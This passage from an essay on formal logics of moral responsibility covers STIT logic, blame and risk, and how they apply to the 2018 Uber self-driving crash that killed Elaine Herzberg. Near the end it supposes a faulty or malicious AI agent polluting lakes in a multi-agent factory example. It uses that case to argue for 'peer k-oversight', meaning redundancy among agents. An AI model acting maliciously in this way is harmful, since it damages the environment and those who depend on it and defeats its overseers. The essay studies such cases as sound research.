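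This condition depends on what the agent knew, not on what she should have known. It therefore excuses the doctor who never read the warning, unless the modeller writes the game as if he had.

American criminal law distinguishes several kinds of guilty mind: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. It also has strict liability, for which the agent's state of mind does not matter. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) expresses some of these by adding knowledge to STIT logic. Suppose you carry a fatal disease without knowing it, sit next to someone on a train and infect him. Your choice made the infection certain, and you could have sat elsewhere, but you did not infect him knowingly.

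Suppose an agent has a duty to make sure of something. In the version of the duty that matches recklessness, she violates it unless she knowingly makes sure, so even taking a chance violates it. In the version that matches "knowingly", she violates it only if she knowingly brings about the opposite. Broersen places a third version between these, in which she violates the duty by knowingly failing to make sure. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) later covered purpose by adding belief and intention in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*.

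One of Broersen's formulas for deliberate action is K[a xstit]φ ∧ ¬K□Xφ. The first half means that agent a knows her choice makes φ true at the next moment. The second half means that she does not know that φ was going to be true whatever anyone did. Naumov and Tao object that the two Ks need different meanings. The first K has to be knowledge at the moment of acting, since she has not chosen before then. They say the second K has to be knowledge from before the act, because φ is certain once she has chosen.

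The second half of this objection seems mistaken. The sign □ covers everything the agent and the others could have done, including the choices she rejected. So she can know that her choice makes φ certain without knowing that φ was unavoidable. If both Ks mean knowledge at the moment of acting, the formula matches Naumov and Tao's own definition of seeing to it. Their claim that Broersen's logic does not fix which kind of knowledge K stands for is stronger.

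### Blame as refraining

Naumov and Tao proved in the same paper that blame is definable from seeing to it. In single-round games, with Bφ for "the agent is blamable for φ" and ST for "the agent sees to it that", the definition is:

Bφ ↔ φ ∧ ST¬ST¬φ

The right-hand side is easier to read in terms of refraining. In STIT logic, to refrain from doing something is to see to it that one does not do it. An agent who refrains in this sense did not do it but had a choice by which she would have done it. So the formula means that φ happened and the agent refrained from preventing it. This is close to the ordinary idea of an omission, and it shows that Naumov and Tao's notion of blame could already be expressed in the kind of logic that Belnap wanted.

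Seeing to it cannot be defined in terms of blame, even when combined with knowledge from before the act. To prove this, Naumov and Tao compare two games in which a single agent, Alice, has three actions. In both games, the first action makes p certain and the third leaves it to chance. The second makes p certain in one game and leaves it to chance in the other. If Alice takes the second action and p happens, she has seen to it in only one of the games. But she could not have guaranteed that p would be false in either game, and every statement about blame and prior knowledge has the same truth value in both. Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, add a complete set of axioms for seeing to it together with prior knowledge.

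The definition of blame fails when agents move one after another. Under Shi's definition for such games, an agent sees to an outcome if she could guarantee it from the start, kept that power throughout, and made the move that removed the last chance of avoiding it. A doctor who leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and cures him on the seventh does not see to his recovery, because the patient could have died in the meantime.

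The Montana governor who refuses clemency after the board has recommended it is counterfactually responsible, but he could not guarantee the prisoner's release from the start. On Shi's definition, he therefore cannot see to the release in any outcome. This leaves him nothing to refrain from, so the formula wrongly implies that he is not responsible. Shi proved that in these games neither counterfactual responsibility nor seeing to it can be defined in terms of the other.

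### The firing squad

All these accounts treat execution by shooting differently. Naumov and Tao discuss a single shooter, a squad with only live rounds, and a squad in which some rifles hold blanks. They cite a United States Army procedure from 1947, in which an officer has eight rifles loaded, one to three of them with blanks, and places them in a rack at random. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it.

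The table gives the result for each shooter, assuming that every live shot would kill, that the shooters fire together and know the others will fire, and that a shooter loses nothing by refusing to fire. Most of the fractions follow from the definitions and do not appear in the papers.

| Who fires | Blamable (Naumov and Tao) | Sees to the death (Naumov and Tao) | Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Degree of blame (Chockler and Halpern) | Degree of blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) |
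|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shooter | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight, all with live rounds | No | Yes | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Eight, one to three with blanks | No | No | 1/7 to 1/5 with a live round, 0 with a blank | 1/8 | 0 |
| Ten, one with a live round | No | No | 1 with the live round, 0 with a blank | 1/10 | 1/10 |

When every rifle in the squad has a live bullet, no shooter could have saved the prisoner alone, but each knows that his own shot is enough to kill. When some rifles hold blanks, the shooters no longer know this. If only one rifle has a live bullet, the marksman who fires it could have prevented the death by holding his fire, so he would be blamable if the definition did not require knowledge. He would also see to the death on Horty and Belnap's definition, which does not mention knowledge.

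Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns no blame to any member of an eight-person firing squad, because the prisoner will die whether or not any particular shooter fires. The fishermen example raises the same problem.

The number of blanks in a firing squad doesn't affect a shooter's degree of blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition. If m of n rifles hold live rounds, each shooter has an m/n chance of holding one, and a degree of responsibility of 1/m if he does. Multiplying these gives 1/n, which doesn't depend on m. Adding a blank makes it less likely that a given shooter helped to kill the prisoner but raises the responsibility of those who did.

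Under Naumov and Tao's definitions, a single blank is enough to clear all eight shooters individually, though the squad remains blamable as a group because its members could all have refused to fire. An organisation could likewise clear its members of individual responsibility by making sure that none of them knows enough to be blamed.

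## What critics say a game cannot settle about AI

Naumov has applied his definitions to one real death involving an AI system. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving equipment hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. A human operator was in the driver's seat.

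### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Naumov models Herzberg's death as a game with three steps. When an object appears in front of the vehicle, the driver can stop or pass control to the autopilot. The autopilot can then stop or hand control back. If it hands control back, the driver can stop or let the car hit the pedestrian. Neither stops the car, and it kills Herzberg. The driver and the autopilot are both counterfactually responsible, because each could have stopped the car at some point. Only the driver is responsible for seeing to it, because her last choice made the death unavoidable.

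Naumov considers this sharing of responsibility a flaw and proposes a redesign. In Uber's system, as he describes it, the autopilot decides when to pass control to the human, so it could have prevented the collision by keeping control and driving safely. In the redesign, only the human decides when to take over. The autopilot then can't guarantee that it will prevent a collision, because she might take over at any time and crash. She alone is therefore responsible for a collision that happens while she is driving.

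Naumov does not discuss a further consequence of the redesign. Suppose the autopilot itself drives into someone. In the original design, the human could not have prevented this, because the autopilot might never have given her control. In the new design, she could have taken over earlier and driven safely, so she is counterfactually responsible for the autopilot's mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. According to its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that it could not avoid a collision within the limits set for its brakes.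 Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it relied on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from DeepLearning.AI, the system alerted her with about 0.2 seconds left.

Naumov writes that the car was designed to pass control to the driver "a few seconds" before a collision. With 1.2 seconds left, the driver probably could not have stopped in time. If so, the last step of his game gives her a choice she did not have. Without that choice, the autopilot saw to the death, because handing over control made it unavoidable. A more realistic game would let both brake at any moment, since the driver's job was to watch the road and intervene. In that game neither saw to the death, because each one's failure to brake left the other free to brake. The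 driver and the autopilot are counterfactually responsible in all three versions, but responsibility for seeing to the death depends on what was possible in the last second or so.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been paying attention. But it also found that Uber, which is not a player in Naumov's game, had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during self-driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

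The criminal case also placed responsibility on the operator. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology. Her criticism applies only partly to the Tempe operator, who could have watched the road. It applies better to Naumov's redesign, which makes a human solely responsible by leaving her to notice when she should take over. The Tempe operator already had much the same job, and the NTSB considered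 her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

### Can a machine be the responsible party?

In Naumov's game, one of the two parties responsible for Herzberg's death is a program. A program can meet Naumov's definition of responsibility, but this does not answer Matthias and Sparrow, who ask which person can fairly be blamed.

It is also unclear in what sense the autopilot could have braked. The software in the car did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB a later version would have braked more than four seconds before impact. The people who wrote and tested the software seem to have been the ones who could have done otherwise.

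Naumov has made two suggestions about this problem. One, in a footnote written with Jiang, is that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, "likely be passed on to their owners and manufacturers". That may be a sensible rule for compensating victims, but it does not answer Matthias's argument about lack of control. In the Tempe case, Uber's own decisions about brakes and operators are a more direct reason to blame it.

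The other suggestion, in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, is to restrict accountability to "proper moral agents". One would then ignore the autopilot and check whether some human could have prevented each harm. Herzberg's death passes this test because the driver could have braked. The result for Sparrow's aircraft depends on where the game starts. There is a gap if it starts after take-off, when no human can stop the bombing, but not if it starts when the officer decides whether to send the aircraft, because he could then prevent the bombing. The game cannot settle whether that earlier decision is enough to make the officer responsible for the bombing, which is what Sparrow and his critics disagree about.

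### Frankfurt's counterexample

The principle of alternative possibilities makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, and Naumov's definition also makes it sufficient. Critics object to both claims.

Frankfurt himself attacked the first half. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not get involved. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in and make sure he did it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge in a footnote that Frankfurt constructed such examples, but they keep the definition.

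Responsibility for seeing to it is a partial reply. If Black might have changed his mind, the act was avoidable until Jones decided, so Jones saw to it. But if Black were replaced by a device that would have forced Jones without fail, the act would have been unavoidable from the start, and Jones would not be responsible in either of Naumov's senses.

Karimian, Khan and Lespérance describe a similar case in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*. Two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink. A waiter serves it, but if she had not, one of the killers would have. On the paper's definition of strategic responsibility, which keeps the other people's plans fixed, the waiter is not responsible for the attempted murder because she could not have prevented it. The paper calls her an "innocent bystander". If she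 had known about the poison and wanted the victim dead, her options would have been the same, but few people would call her innocent. The paper leaves knowledge and intention to future work.

### Duties and the start of the game

Someone who seems to have done nothing wrong can also count as responsible under the definition. Jiang and Naumov describe an accident Naumov's uncle had soon after buying his first car. He braked when a traffic light turned yellow, and the lorry behind ran into him and broke his neck, though he recovered. In their model, if the uncle brakes, the two vehicles collide whatever the lorry driver does, so the uncle is responsible and the lorry driver is not. Jiang and Naumov seem content with this, and remark that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known how much inertia a lorry has.

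Most people would ask why the lorry was so close. If the game began a minute earlier, when the lorry driver was choosing how much distance to keep, he could have prevented the collision too. The definition does not specify when a game should begin. It also leaves out duties, such as a driver's duty to leave enough room to stop. In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov sets traffic rules aside to separate responsibility for a crash from rule-breaking. Jiang and Naumov's model does include one norm, a formula defining which combinations of actions are impermissible. A modeller could use it to count driving too close as a harm in itself, but she would then have decided the question before doing any mathematics.

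Who is held responsible also depends on who is included as a player. If Uber is added to the Herzberg game, it is counterfactually responsible because it could have kept its cars off public roads. If Herzberg is added, she is too, because she could have stayed off the road. The NTSB listed her crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Investigators need to know everyone who could have prevented a death, but the definition treats a company that switched off a safety system and a woman crossing the road in the same way.

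Karimian and colleagues narrow the list by requiring that a responsible group also helped cause the outcome. Only the two killers together meet both conditions. The waiter helped cause the attempt but could not have prevented it, while the guard could have prevented it but did not help cause it. Excusing the guard would be right if he were a passer-by, but his job is to intervene. Karimian and colleagues suggest adding obligations to the logic, so that a daycare worker, for example, would bear more responsibility for a child than other bystanders do, but someone would still have to decide what those obligations are.

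### Guarantees and risks

If three people vote on whether to kill a cat and all vote yes, no individual is responsible under Naumov's definitions, as in the 11–0 election.

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) gives a more elaborate example. Four community leaders visit a king, each with a pill to drop in the king's wine. Two pills contain poison (1 and 3 grams), and two contain an antidote (3 and 5 grams). Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 leftover grams of either will kill him. The leaders with poison go first, and nobody sees what anyone else does. All four drop their pills, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

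No leader could have guaranteed his survival alone, so Yazdanpanah and colleagues look for the smallest groups that could have. They find four. The leader with the 5-gram pill belongs to three, and each of the others belongs to two. They then divide responsibility among individuals using the Shapley value, which here gives half to the leader with the 5-gram pill and a sixth to each of the others.

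Another remedy is to stop requiring a guarantee. Naumov mentions two such approaches as possible extensions of his work. Best-effort responsibility, which he attributes to Braham and van Hees, gives agents credit for trying to prevent a harm. Probabilistic responsibility, which he attributes to Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte, takes probabilities into account. Either would probably make all three voters responsible for the cat's death, since each could have tried to save it by voting no, which would also have made its death less likely.

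In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) criticise a kind of definition and cite an earlier paper by Naumov and Tao among those that use it. They object both to the guarantee and to the requirement that the harm actually happen. In one of their examples, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and a medical adviser can choose among three treatments. In another, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, and it can keep that speed, go faster or stop at a parking lot.

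Gladyshev and colleagues propose two alternatives, neither of which depends on whether the harm happens. Under the first, agents are responsible if they knew of an action that would have made the risk lower. Under the second, they are responsible if they raised the risk above its starting level when they knew how to avoid doing so.

| Choice | Risk of harm | Responsible on the usual definition | Responsible for not minimising risk | Responsible for increasing risk |
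|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | No | Yes | No |
| Treatment B | 30% | No | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 10% | No | No | No |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | If there is an accident | Yes | No |
| Car goes faster | 0.005% | If there is an accident | Yes | Yes |
| Car stops | 0% | No | No | No |

As with the lever that might have saved a sixth person, the usual definition is too lenient towards an adviser who chooses treatment A. It is arguably too harsh on a car that has an accident at normal speed, because the car counts as blameworthy if it could have parked. Neither alternative works well in both examples, since a car is to blame for driving normally under the first, and an adviser who picks the worst treatment is not to blame under the second. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different settings need different definitions. They consider their main contribution to be the logic,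 which can express all of these definitions and has an efficient procedure for checking them against a model.

The law already punishes some people for creating risks. Gladyshev and colleagues mention reckless driving and leaving a gun where a child can reach it, as the grandfather did in Naumov and Tao's first example. The Tempe operator pleaded guilty to an offence of this kind. She would have created the same risk by watching her phone even if nobody had crossed the road.

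### Is shared responsibility a defect?

Naumov's redesign of the Uber car assumes that it is bad for two parties to be responsible for the same harm. Naumov and Tao (2025) give two reasons for this in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. Agents who share responsibility may each leave it to the others to act (the bystander effect), and afterwards they may blame one another (a "circle of blame"). For example, if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden him.

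Diffusion of responsibility is hard to avoid without concentrating power. Naumov and Tao consider decision-making mechanisms in which agents act one at a time and know what happened earlier. They prove that any such mechanism without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and that with only two agents it is a dictatorship.

For yes-or-no decisions, the two-agent result has a short proof. In a finite game of this kind, if one agent cannot force a result, the other can force the opposite. So either Ann can force a yes or Bob can force a no, and either Ann can force a no or Bob can force a yes. If neither is a dictator, both must be able to force the same result. If that result is a no, then whenever the decision is yes, each could have prevented it, and they share responsibility.

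The theorem does not cover simultaneous voting. A majority vote by paper ballot has no dictator and no diffusion, but with three or more voters, diffusion is absent because no individual is responsible. Naumov also suggests withholding information from some agents so that they do not know enough to be responsible. This removes the diffusion but may make harm more likely, since an agent who knows less is less able to prevent it.

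Mohsen and Naumov (2026) treat shared responsibility as a goal. They recommend "peer *k*-oversight", which requires at least *k* agents to be responsible for every harm, as a way to make systems of unreliable AI agents more trustworthy. In their example, a company has six factories around three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste in one of two lakes, four factories can reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. The factories act in order. If one AI agent controls all six, it alone is responsible when fish die.

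Now suppose three agents control factories 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6, respectively. If the first three factories use three different lakes, no lake can receive enough waste to kill its fish. Otherwise, two of them have used the same lake, and only two of the remaining factories can reach it. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent can save the fish by dumping elsewhere. If the fish die, both agents are responsible. The fish are therefore safe even if one agent is faulty or malicious, as long as the others act to save them.

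Naumov and Tao call this diffusion, since more than one agent could have prevented the harm. Safety engineers call it redundancy, and the NTSB thought Uber had too little of it. It criticised Uber for disabling the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it and for removing the second operator. If a mechanism has no diffusion, at most one agent could have prevented a given harm, so nobody else can make up for that agent's mistake.

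Whether the benefits of redundancy outweigh the bystander effect is an empirical question that the games cannot settle, because they describe what agents can do, not how likely they are to pay attention. The Tempe crash is some evidence for both sides. The operator stopped watching a car that usually drove itself, much as the bystander effect would predict, but a second operator might have seen Herzberg in time. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring in real time whether operators were paying attention.
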